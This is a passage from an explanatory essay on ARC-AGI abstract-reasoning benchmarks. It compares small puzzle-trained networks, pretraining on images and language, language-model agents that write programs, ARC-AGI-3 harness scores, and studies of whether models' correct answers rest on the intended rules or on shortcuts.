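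Such a network has no label for an unfamiliar puzzle until it has trained on the puzzle's worked examples, so it must change its weights before it can answer. Lake and Baroni's network, by contrast, could interpret a new language from examples with its weights fixed.

### One network for each puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present CompressARC, a method that starts a new network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it only on that puzzle. It relies on the idea that finding a rule is much the same as finding a short description.

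The red-and-blue puzzle shows why. In each pair, the right-hand grid has eight cells that the left-hand grid lacks, four yellow and four orange. Listing these cells takes about six bits for each position and three for each colour, or nearly 80 bits per pair. Stating the rule once replaces all these lists, so with several pairs the rule soon becomes the shorter description.

CompressARC searches for a short description by gradually adjusting the network. Training reduces an estimate of the total number of bits needed to specify the information the network works from and to correct its errors on the known grids. The network also produces the missing test grid, but it receives no correction on that grid. If it has found a compact way to produce the known grids, the same process will probably fill in the missing one correctly.

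The network has only 76,000 weights. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. That is remarkable for a system trained only on the puzzle it is solving, but its design helps it a good deal. Liao and Gu built the network so that if someone rotates, reflects or recolours a puzzle, its processing changes to match. It therefore doesn't have to learn that a rotated shape is still the same shape.

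### Scores on the two versions of ARC

The next table shows results on the public evaluation sets. The Universal Reasoning Model (URM) is a relative of TRM, and STRM is the simplified version by Glass and colleagues.

| Solver | Published | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 2025 | 20 | – |
| TRM | October 2025 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| URM | December 2025 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Model by Shakhvalieva and colleagues | September 2026 | 59.5 | 11.7 |
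| STRM | November 2026 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

The models were not compared under equal conditions. Glass and colleagues quote URM's scores for a single attempt, whereas TRM, STRM and the model by Shakhvalieva and colleagues had two attempts. They also point out that URM had twice as many layers as TRM and trained for twice as long. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained a two-layer URM, it scored 53.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, even with two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation puzzles, so STRM's lead over TRM on that benchmark amounts to less than one puzzle.

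All these solvers do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) notes that the benchmark's makers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and that most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. Networks also struggled to combine familiar rules in many of the tests of systematic generalisation.

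Another experiment by Shakhvalieva and colleagues gives reason not to blame the narrowness of the training puzzles too quickly. They trained a network to restore the missing plus, minus, times and division signs in arithmetic problems, given the numbers and the answer. The answers ran from 0 to 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in one test.

The researchers kept the problems and the network the same and varied only how many refinement steps the training corrections reached back through. With one setting, the network solved 99.6 per cent of problems within its training range and 17.9 per cent of those outside it. With another, it solved 96.3 per cent within the range and 71.2 per cent outside it. Someone who tried only the first setting might have concluded that such problems can't teach a network to go beyond its training range.

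A much higher ARC-AGI-2 score comes from the 2026 contest. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article by Faisal (2026), reports that a model with 76 million parameters, "trained from scratch", scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. Despite its name, the leaderboard uses puzzles that contestants cannot see, as *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) explains. These puzzles are therefore different from those in the table, and the model's designers could not have studied them.

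This could be the best evidence yet for the puzzles-alone claim, but Faisal devotes one sentence to the model and doesn't say what it was trained on. "From scratch" normally means that a network's weights were random at the start. Such a network could still be trained on millions of puzzles generated by hand-written programs, or even by a language model. Until we know what the model was trained on, its score shows that a small model can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2, but not how much training material it needed.

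### A thousand copies of one puzzle

Among the solvers whose methods are known, TRM and its relatives expand every training puzzle into about 1,000 copies, a form of data augmentation.

In the first pair of the red-and-blue puzzle, the red cell is in row 3, column 3 of a nine-by-nine grid. The four yellow cells that appear at its corners are in rows 2 and 4, columns 2 and 4. Suppose the software makes one copy as follows:

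1. It rotates both grids a quarter-turn clockwise. The red cell moves to row 3, column 7, and the yellow cells are now in columns 6 and 8.
2. It changes red to green and yellow to purple throughout.
3. It shifts the grids to another part of the 30-by-30 canvas.

The network now has an exercise in which a green cell gains purple corners in a different place. A grid has eight orientations, counting reflections. If black remains the background, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. That allows about 2.9 million versions before any shifting, and the software draws its thousand versions from these.

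Each version needs its own label, because "green gets purple corners" is a different rule from "red gets yellow corners". *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model when its labels contain more than 100 million parameters, and compares it to a lookup table.

The copies give the network information that the original puzzle lacks. Three pairs of grids with red and blue cells provide no evidence that a green version would work the same way. The designers know that it would, and they use the copies to pass this knowledge on. The network learns that orientation, choice of colours and position on the canvas make no difference as long as the whole puzzle changes in the same way. It also learns about rules missing from the original puzzles. If shapes fall to the bottom of the grid in one puzzle, its rotated copies show that shapes could also slide to one side.

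Chollet lists geometric transformations among the core-knowledge priors he assumes an ARC solver already has, so the copies teach part of that knowledge. Giving the network each cell's coordinates adds more geometric knowledge, and CompressARC has similar knowledge built into its architecture. People supplied the knowledge in all these cases, and they mostly didn't learn it from grid puzzles.

This help may not account for most of the success. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a surprising amount of the performance survives without transformed copies, and expresses regret at having used them at all. It also expresses hope that future solvers will manage without either copies or built-in assumptions about the puzzles.

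### Puzzle generators and the test's own examples

Some solvers also learn from generators, which are programs that produce new examples of a puzzle. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several collections of generators. The first, RE-ARC, has one for each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

A generator for the red-and-blue puzzle might choose a grid size, scatter some red and blue cells, and draw the right neighbours around each. Its programmer has to decide what may vary. The number of red cells can change, for instance, but the yellow cells must always be at the corners. Someone who sees only three pairs has to guess which features are essential, but a network trained on thousands of generated pairs can learn which ones stay the same, so the programmer has done part of the abstraction for it.

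*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes a solver called VARC that uses hundreds of thousands of RE-ARC examples in addition to the original puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training + Re-ARC* reports that TRM's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 8 to about 15 per cent when the machine-learning group Trelis added RE-ARC to the model's training and doubled the length of training. Longer training may explain some of the gain. RE-ARC's generators cover only training puzzles, so any benefit they bring on the evaluation puzzles must come from something more general than the individual rules.

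TRM and related models also train on the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles. Critics have called this training on the test. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* replies that the network never sees the answers, and that the worked examples are there for the solver to learn from. This is fair, since a person studies them too. The contest's rules also allow test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on these examples before it answers.

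The post concedes more to a second criticism, that the network trains on all the evaluation puzzles at once, whereas test-time training usually takes one puzzle at a time. VARC avoids this problem by adapting to each test puzzle separately after its general training. When the ordinary transformer trained on each puzzle alone, its score fell from 44 to 20 per cent, the same as CompressARC's. So more than half of its success depended on learning from many puzzles together. This is encouraging for the puzzles-alone claim, because it suggests that something learned from one puzzle helps with another.

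It is also what ARC's designers intended. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the public training puzzles are meant to expose solvers to all the core knowledge that the test requires. A network might therefore acquire some core knowledge from puzzles, but only because people who already had it chose the puzzles for that purpose.

### Charging for priors and experience

Chollet's measure of intelligence offers a way to take all this help into account. In a simplified form, it is

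*I* = average over tasks of [*w* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

where:

- *I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks;
- *w* is the value placed on reaching a required level of skill at a task, and is zero if the system doesn't reach it;
- *G* is how hard it is to generalise to the task, measured as the share of the solution that the simplest rule fitting the training material leaves unexplained;
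- *P* is the system's priors, the share of the solution it has before training;
- *E* is its experience, the relevant new information it receives in training, measured on the same scale as *P*.

Under Chollet's formula, a system earns more credit for a task that is unlike its training. He defines this difference using the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for deciding what to count than for producing a score.

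Suppose a network solves a task with *w* = 1 and *G* = 0.4. Its designers estimate that it started with *P* = 0.1 and gained *E* = 0.4 from the puzzles, so its intelligence on this task is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If rotated and recoloured copies supplied another 0.3 that the designers forgot to count, the correct figure is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

The result is the same whether the extra 0.3 belongs to *P* or to *E*. CompressARC has knowledge of symmetry built into its network, whereas TRM gets it from its training data. This difference matters a great deal in the debate about core knowledge, but it doesn't affect efficiency as Chollet's formula defines it.

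TRM also gets extensive practice. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training TRM takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples in each, or about 576 million exercises if every round of refinement on the same grid counts separately. *E* is much smaller than this number suggests, because the formula counts only new and relevant information, and repeated copies of an exercise add little. But TRM clearly needs far more practice than a person trying ARC for the first time.

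When people solve these puzzles, their priors and experience must be taken into account too. Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge reduces an adult's advantage but does not remove it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a pretrained language model that scored 87.22 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. For any such system, everything relevant in the text the model was trained on must be taken into account.

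On this basis, CompressARC's 20 per cent may be more impressive than STRM's 50 per cent, because CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving. How impressive it is depends on how much of each solution Liao and Gu had already built into the network, which nobody has measured.

### A solver with its priors written down

Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each left-hand grid into its right-hand one. The search is evolutionary, altering promising programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot's knowledge of grids is therefore all written in code that people can read.

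AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33 per cent) in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. It needs no prior training and about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. On the same set, STRM solved about 10 puzzles, the model by Shakhvalieva and colleagues 14, and URM about 19. With so few puzzles, these differences could easily be due to chance. AlexNot, which uses a person's list of useful concepts, thus did about as well as the models trained at length on puzzles and their copies, and none of them did very well.

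This gives modest support to those who want to build core knowledge in. It shows that such knowledge can replace a great deal of training, but not that a more capable system would need it built in. When choosing the pattern-matchers, Case and Danger could draw on years of published ARC puzzles to decide which concepts would be useful, so some of the benefit may have been specific to ARC. They also count "same-different" as core knowledge, which Carey would dispute.

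Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. They report that it did better than either method alone, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

Mitchell complained that Raven-style networks couldn't transfer their skill to any other task, and work on newer solvers has done little to address this. Shakhvalieva and colleagues used essentially the same design for Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic and ARC, but trained a separate network for each. Their training method works in several domains, but they did not test whether learning one kind of puzzle helps a network learn the next. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to rediscover differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. Knowledge about coloured shapes can hardly have helped, so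 what carried over was presumably the search method, which people had designed.

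## How much do language and natural images add on the same puzzles?

TRM and its relatives are trained only on grid puzzles. A researcher can test whether broader training would help by training one copy of a network on photographs or text before the puzzles, and comparing it with a copy trained only on the puzzles. Photographs suit this experiment better than text because a university laboratory can afford to train a small vision network twice, but very few laboratories can afford to retrain a large language model.

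### A puzzle as a picture

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out that many ARC rules are visual or physical, such as mirroring a shape, restoring a damaged pattern's symmetry or letting loose cells drop as if they had weight. Most earlier solvers turned each grid into a string of symbols, like a sentence. Hu and colleagues treat the grid as a picture that a network has to convert into another picture, much as other vision programs label every pixel of a street scene "road", "car" or "tree". Their solver, VARC, learns from the 400 public training puzzles and about 1,000 RE-ARC examples of each.

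VARC's software first enlarges the grid by a whole-number factor and places it at random on a canvas of 64 by 64 squares. For example, a nine-by-nine grid enlarged by a factor of three covers 27 by 27 squares. The software then cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of two squares by two, and a standard vision transformer processes these, with a record of each patch's row and column. A patch can have 10,000 combinations of colours, compared with ten colours for a single cell. Hu and colleagues think this variety discourages the network from memorising and pushes it to learn about space.

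Like TRM, VARC learns a label for each puzzle. It needs one because the same left-hand grid can occur in puzzles with different rules, as *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) notes. For a new puzzle, VARC starts with a random label and trains for about 70 seconds on the worked examples and transformed copies of them. It then answers 510 versions of the test grid and takes a vote, as TRM does.

VARC, which has 18 million weights, solved 54.5 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about ten percentage points more than TRM. A combination of several such networks reached 60.4 per cent, matching the human average reported in an earlier study.

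VARC was not trained on photographs, however. Its visual knowledge comes from assumptions its designers built into the canvas and the network, mainly that neighbouring squares belong together and that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. Hu and colleagues suggest that people solve such puzzles by analogy with common sense, much of which they could have learned by looking at the world. VARC's success shows how well a model can do on these puzzles with a few visual assumptions and none of that experience.

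### Starting from photographs

Three of VARC's designers and two other researchers then tried training on photographs. Their paper, *Natural Image Pretraining Improves Abstract Reasoning* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026), presents a solver named Nat-ARC. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* describes it as similar to VARC but built on an actual vision model. This model was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels saying what the pictures show. It then adjusted its weights on each ARC puzzle's worked examples before answering.

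The title states the conclusion that Ding and colleagues drew. A gain from photographs is especially interesting because it has few possible explanations. The model learned without captions or labels, and photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects presumably include no ARC puzzles. If such pictures help with coloured grids, the benefit must come from something general, such as seeing a connected region as one thing or noticing that two halves match.

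But Nat-ARC differs from VARC in more than its use of photographs. VARC works on a grid of colour codes, whereas Nat-ARC's vision model was made for real images. Any difference between their scores could therefore come from the photographs, the model's design or the form in which it receives the puzzle. Comparing Nat-ARC with a copy of the same vision model that starts from random weights would isolate the effect of the photographs. Both models would need equal practice on each test puzzle, because the amount of practice can change the result considerably.

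### How practice changes the comparison

Adrien Deliège and Marc Van Droogenbroeck measured this effect for VARC and TRM in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They trained both networks on the original ARC puzzles and transformed copies, without the generated pairs. Some networks first trained on the 400 public training puzzles, while others started from random weights on each evaluation puzzle. They also varied how much the networks trained on each evaluation puzzle. The small budget used each worked example about 5,100 times, counting transformed copies, and the large budget about 100,100 times. VARC normally uses the small budget and TRM the large one.

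The table gives the best score for each combination, in per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

| Network | Earlier training on ARC puzzles | Small practice budget | Large practice budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | No | 26.1 | 35.5 |
| VARC | Yes | 34.9 | 40.0 |
| TRM | No | 2.4 | 19.6 |
| TRM | Yes | 32.3 | 37.5 |

Pretraining adds almost nine points to VARC's best score on the small budget but only four and a half on the large one. So even with one network and one set of puzzles, the gain from pretraining depends on the budget. VARC without pretraining on the large budget also scored slightly higher than every pretrained VARC on the small budget. Someone who compared two solvers without checking their budgets could easily be wrong about why one scored higher.

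VARC did worse in all eight comparisons when the researchers raised the number of transformed versions of each puzzle in its earlier training from 51 to 1,001 while keeping the total amount of training the same. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also caution against ranking VARC against TRM, because VARC has more than twice as many weights.

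Their experiment tests the effect of earlier training on puzzles, not on photographs. It does show which other choices a fair test of photographs must control, and how much they can matter. VARC's published score of 54.5 per cent is 14.5 points above its best score in this experiment. The missing RE-ARC pairs probably account for much of that gap, since Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck note that these pairs greatly improve VARC's performance.

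*Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) examines whether pretrained vision models already represent different puzzle rules differently. The researchers average a model's representations of several examples of each puzzle, then check whether a new example falls closest to the average for its own puzzle. A random guess would be right 0.13 per cent of the time. They report that colour alone does not explain the method's accuracy, which suggests that pretrained models represent something about the rules. But the training data for the full solver include about 700,000 generated pairs and more than 160,000 synthetic rules, so a high score from that solver would be weak evidence that the earlier visual training had helped.

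*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2026) compares two kinds of rich experience, using models pretrained on video and models pretrained on text. Each model had a small set of additional weights for learning new tasks, which included ARC puzzles, visual games and route planning. The tasks were given to the video models as images and to the language models as text. The video models learned from fewer examples than the language models. Video may be the better preparation for such tasks, but the difference in task format could also explain the result. Comparing two pretrained models also does not show how much either gained over a model with no pretraining.

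### Describing the rules in words

The same approach is possible with language if the solver is small. Ye, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, gave VARC descriptions of its training puzzles. The descriptions came from LARC, a collection in which members of the public explain ARC rules in their own words. Many were long or muddled, so Ye and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to shorten them to statements such as "Fill the enclosed area with blue". A second pretrained model, CLIP, then turned each statement into a list of numbers.

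During training, VARC still had to solve puzzles, but it also had to bring its internal representation of each puzzle close to the numbers for the matching description and far from those for the other descriptions. Ye and colleagues hoped that this would make the network represent ideas such as filling or cropping instead of accidental patterns of coloured cells. They removed the language components before the test because new puzzles come without descriptions. The solver, called L-VARC, is therefore the same size as VARC when it answers.

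| Test | Attempts allowed | VARC (%) | L-VARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | One | 49.75 | 50.62 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two | 55.63 | 55.37 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | One | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Two | 7.08 | 7.50 |

On a single attempt, language guidance raised the score by 0.87 points on ARC-AGI-1, or three or four puzzles out of 400, and by 0.42 points on ARC-AGI-2, or half a puzzle out of 120. With the usual two attempts, L-VARC did slightly worse than VARC on ARC-AGI-1. These results are consistent with no effect. L-VARC did clearly better on one puzzle that Ye and colleagues chose as an illustration, in which the solver has to crop a green object and ignore distractors. L-VARC's correct answer got 48 votes, while VARC's leading answer was wrong and got 6.

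Even a larger gain would have been hard to interpret. The descriptions state the rules of the training puzzles, so they are more like the rule names that Barrett and colleagues added to Raven-style problems than like the language a child hears. CLIP had also learned from captioned pictures, so its representation of a phrase like "enclosed area" depends on images as well as words.

An older experiment found a clearer effect, though on a different measure. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a grid, one tile at a time. Some agents also learned from people's descriptions of the patterns, or from short programs that could draw them. These agents behaved more like people than did agents that learned from computer-written descriptions or from programs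 without reusable parts.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that abstraction was the important factor. A person who describes a pattern as a "big diagonal line" leaves out the individual tiles, and a program that reuses a line-drawing routine does the same. Programs could provide this benefit without any English, so the result does not depend on language itself. The result also concerns whether agents resemble people, which they can do without solving more puzzles.

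### Writing a program and checking it

L-VARC cannot use language when it works on a new puzzle. A system built on a large language model can describe a possible rule, write it as a program and test it before submitting an answer.

The winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal's report on the ARC Prize results of 4 December. The 2026 winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Three other teams passed 85 per cent, and all the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection. Faisal doesn't explain how Chen's system works, but Frieder explains the entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard.

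Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies act as independent agents, each with its own workspace. Each agent writes and tests a program meant to turn the left-hand grids into the right-hand ones. Another component, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

The red-and-blue puzzle from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* shows why testing is so useful. Suppose an agent's first program puts yellow cells directly above, below, left and right of every red cell. When the agent runs it on the first worked example, the yellow cells are in the wrong places, so it tries the corners. Now the red cells come out right but the blue ones still have no neighbours, and the agent adds a second instruction. Once the program reproduces every worked example, the agent runs it on the test grid. A network such as VARC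 has to predict each cell and sometimes leaves gaps in an area it should fill, whereas a correct program fills the whole area. (A program can also fit every example for the wrong reason.)

Entrants to the ARC-AGI-2 contest had four graphics cards and twelve hours, which made it hard to use such a large model. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored most of the rest at only three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to compensate for the loss of precision. One submission also used weights from reinforcement learning. Frieder found no single decisive technique and attributes the score to many choices that complement one another.

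### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with games. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. The agent isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to work these out by trying actions and watching what changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the games assume only core knowledge and that people can solve all of them.

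Unlike the static puzzles, these games test whether a solver can work out goals and learn from its own actions, although their world is just as idealised.

The scoring follows Chollet's interest in efficiency. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that it compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The measure counts moves in the game, but not the computation behind each move or what the model learned beforehand.

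A harness is the software that gives a model its memory, its tools and the loop in which it acts. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses the history when it becomes too long. Neither harness changes the model's weights or gives it information about the games. The table shows ARC-AGI-3 scores in per cent. ARC Prize reported those for GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal reported the rest.

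| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra thus gains about 30 points when it can keep its own reasoning, and Gemini 4 Argon gains nearly 48. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official leaderboard runs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

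ARC Prize's figures suggest that GPT-6 Astra's low scores in the standard harness reflect poor memory at least as much as poor abstraction. In that harness, its score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored over 98 per cent at every setting from medium up, and the whole test cost less. A model that doesn't retain its reasoning for a move presumably has to work out parts of the game again, and extra reasoning partly makes up for this.

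The right score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it. The adapter is a better test of whether a model can do what people do, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema. It has a model identify the objects and variables in a game, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent in ARC Prize's evaluation and 95.35 per cent with Schema. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with Schema at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, but the improvement is far too large for the reruns alone to explain. Unlike the adapter,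 Schema supplies a method that its designers chose, including the instruction to look for objects, so some of the credit for the improvement belongs to them.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, needed less guidance of this kind. ARC Prize observed that the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

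Frieder's entry for the ARC-AGI-3 contest works in a similar way. Each agent tests an idea with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything an agent learns about a game is in these files and in the text the model is currently processing. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Language and code let these agents keep track of ideas while testing them, and may also contribute knowledge of the world.

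### What the 50-point gap can show

On the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, Frieder's system scored more than 50 points higher than the 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. This comparison is fairer than most because both systems were tested on the same hidden puzzles. Only Frieder's system had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, but the difference in scores may not be due entirely to that richer experience.

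The systems differ in many other ways. Frieder's model began with about 2,300 times as many parameters, though he later removed some, and its original training must have used far more computation. It also worked inside software that let it write, run and correct programs. A puzzle-trained network couldn't have used that software, because it has no language for writing programs.

Size and a great deal of text were not enough by themselves to do well on these puzzles. Ye and colleagues list scores of 15.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters. VARC did much better on both with 18 million parameters and no text. The comparison favours VARC, which trained on ARC puzzles and practised on each new one before answering. Still, R1 did badly despite its rich experience of text, so the systems of December 2026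 must differ from it in more than access to human writing.

Part of the difference in scores comes from better software. Ye and colleagues' list also includes the language model Grok 4, which scored 66.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A system custom-built around the same model scored 79.6 and 29.4 per cent.

Training on code probably also explains part of the gap, given how these systems work. Code is hard to place in the argument over rich experience because it resembles both sides. People write programs for real purposes, and a large collection of them is varied. But each program follows exact formal rules, and learning to write one that passes its tests is more like solving a letter-string puzzle than walking round a room. Developers also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. If this kind of practice accounts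 for much of the gap, the gap is about as good evidence for training on a wide range of idealised tasks as it is for natural experience.

Familiarity with ARC is harder to rule out. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with solutions, discussions and programs that generate more examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck study small networks partly because outsiders can't tell whether a company's language model is reasoning afresh or has seen similar tasks. The hidden test puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but not from learning what ARC rules tend to be like. Frieder's system also records its agents' work for further training, so the submission with reinforcement learning had probably trained on puzzles of this type. The model trained from scratch presumably had too.

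The 50-point gap between these two systems counts against a strong version of the puzzles-alone claim, on which a small network that practises on enough grids will soon match systems with wider training. The best small networks remain far behind. But the gap does not show which part of the wider training made the difference, because text, code, size, computation and familiarity with ARC all increased together. Photographs offer a much cleaner test. A vision model trained only on ImageNet has had no exposure to programs or discussions of ARC, and it can be compared with an otherwise identical network that has random weights. Even a gain of a few points from photographs would therefore be better evidence for rich experience than the 50-point gap.

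## Do high puzzle scores show humanlike abstraction?

The ARC contests count a puzzle as solved if the solver's grid matches the designer's, however the solver arrived at it. A solver can therefore succeed with a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples by accident and would fail on slightly different grids. The networks that answered RAVEN problems without using the pattern relied on a shortcut, and shortcuts could also contribute to a high ARC score.

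### Two rules that fit the same examples

Language models usually receive ARC puzzles as text, with a digit for each colour. Black is 0, blue 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4 and grey 5. The digits are only labels, so their numerical order has no meaning.

Suppose each left-hand grid has three shapes, one above another, and only one of them remains in the right-hand grid. (These grids are invented, but they follow a real puzzle.)

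| Grid | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Shape that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Blue (1), 2 cells | Green (3), 6 cells | Red (2), 3 cells | Green |
| Second example | Blue (1), 4 cells | Grey (5), 4 cells | Red (2), 4 cells | Grey |
| Test | Yellow (4), 6 cells | Red (2), 2 cells | Grey (5), 8 cells | ? |

Most people would probably say that the top and bottom shapes disappear. But you could also rank the shapes by number of cells, rank shapes of equal size by colour code, and remove the two lowest. In the first example, this ranking rule removes blue and red because they are the smallest. In the second, all the shapes have four cells, so it removes blue and red because they have the lowest codes. Both rules fit both examples, but they give different answers for the test grid. The position rule leaves the red shape, whereas the ranking rule leaves the grey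 one. Only the position rule still works when the shapes change size or colour.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the real puzzle to three models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated the rule about position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the ranking rule but got the test grid wrong. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples.

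Checking the grid exposed Gemini's shortcut, but it doesn't always reveal one. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours and choose the one with the second-smallest code. That rule fits the examples and gives the right answer on the test grid, so it would count as a success under ordinary scoring.

### Ten puzzles for each concept

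Both puzzles come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, which Mitchell's group designed to make shortcuts less useful. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". It has ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in all.

In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the shapes that match. In another, it keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. A solver could get any one of these right by accident, but a single shortcut is unlikely to work on all ten puzzles. The designers admit that a few puzzles are ambiguous and that a few allow a shortcut, such as copying the test grid unchanged.

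They also made the puzzles easier than Chollet's, because a test that nearly every machine fails cannot reveal progress. In 2023, with three attempts at each test grid, people averaged 91 per cent across the 16 concepts. The winning program from a 2020 ARC contest, which searched for combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, averaged 51 per cent, and GPT-4 averaged 19 per cent. People's mistakes often showed that they had understood the concept. For example, one participant copied a shape to the right place but also deleted the original. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

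### The rules behind correct answers

Two years later, the best models had caught up with people on these puzzles, at least in text form. Beger and colleagues tested whether the models had also found the concepts behind the puzzles. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt at each test grid, both as text and as an image, and compared the models' rules with rules that people in the 2023 study had written after answering correctly.

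The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the designers' concept, an unintended rule fits all the examples but uses another idea, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. The models in the table had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The last four columns divide up the correct answers, and for the models they cover only the text condition.

| Solver | Accuracy from text (%) | Accuracy from images (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) | Unclear or missing rule (%) |
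|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | – | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 was slightly more accurate when given the puzzles as text than people were when given them as pictures. But 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7 per cent of people's.

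The real difference could be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, and leaving out the unclassified rules gives a human figure of 9 per cent.

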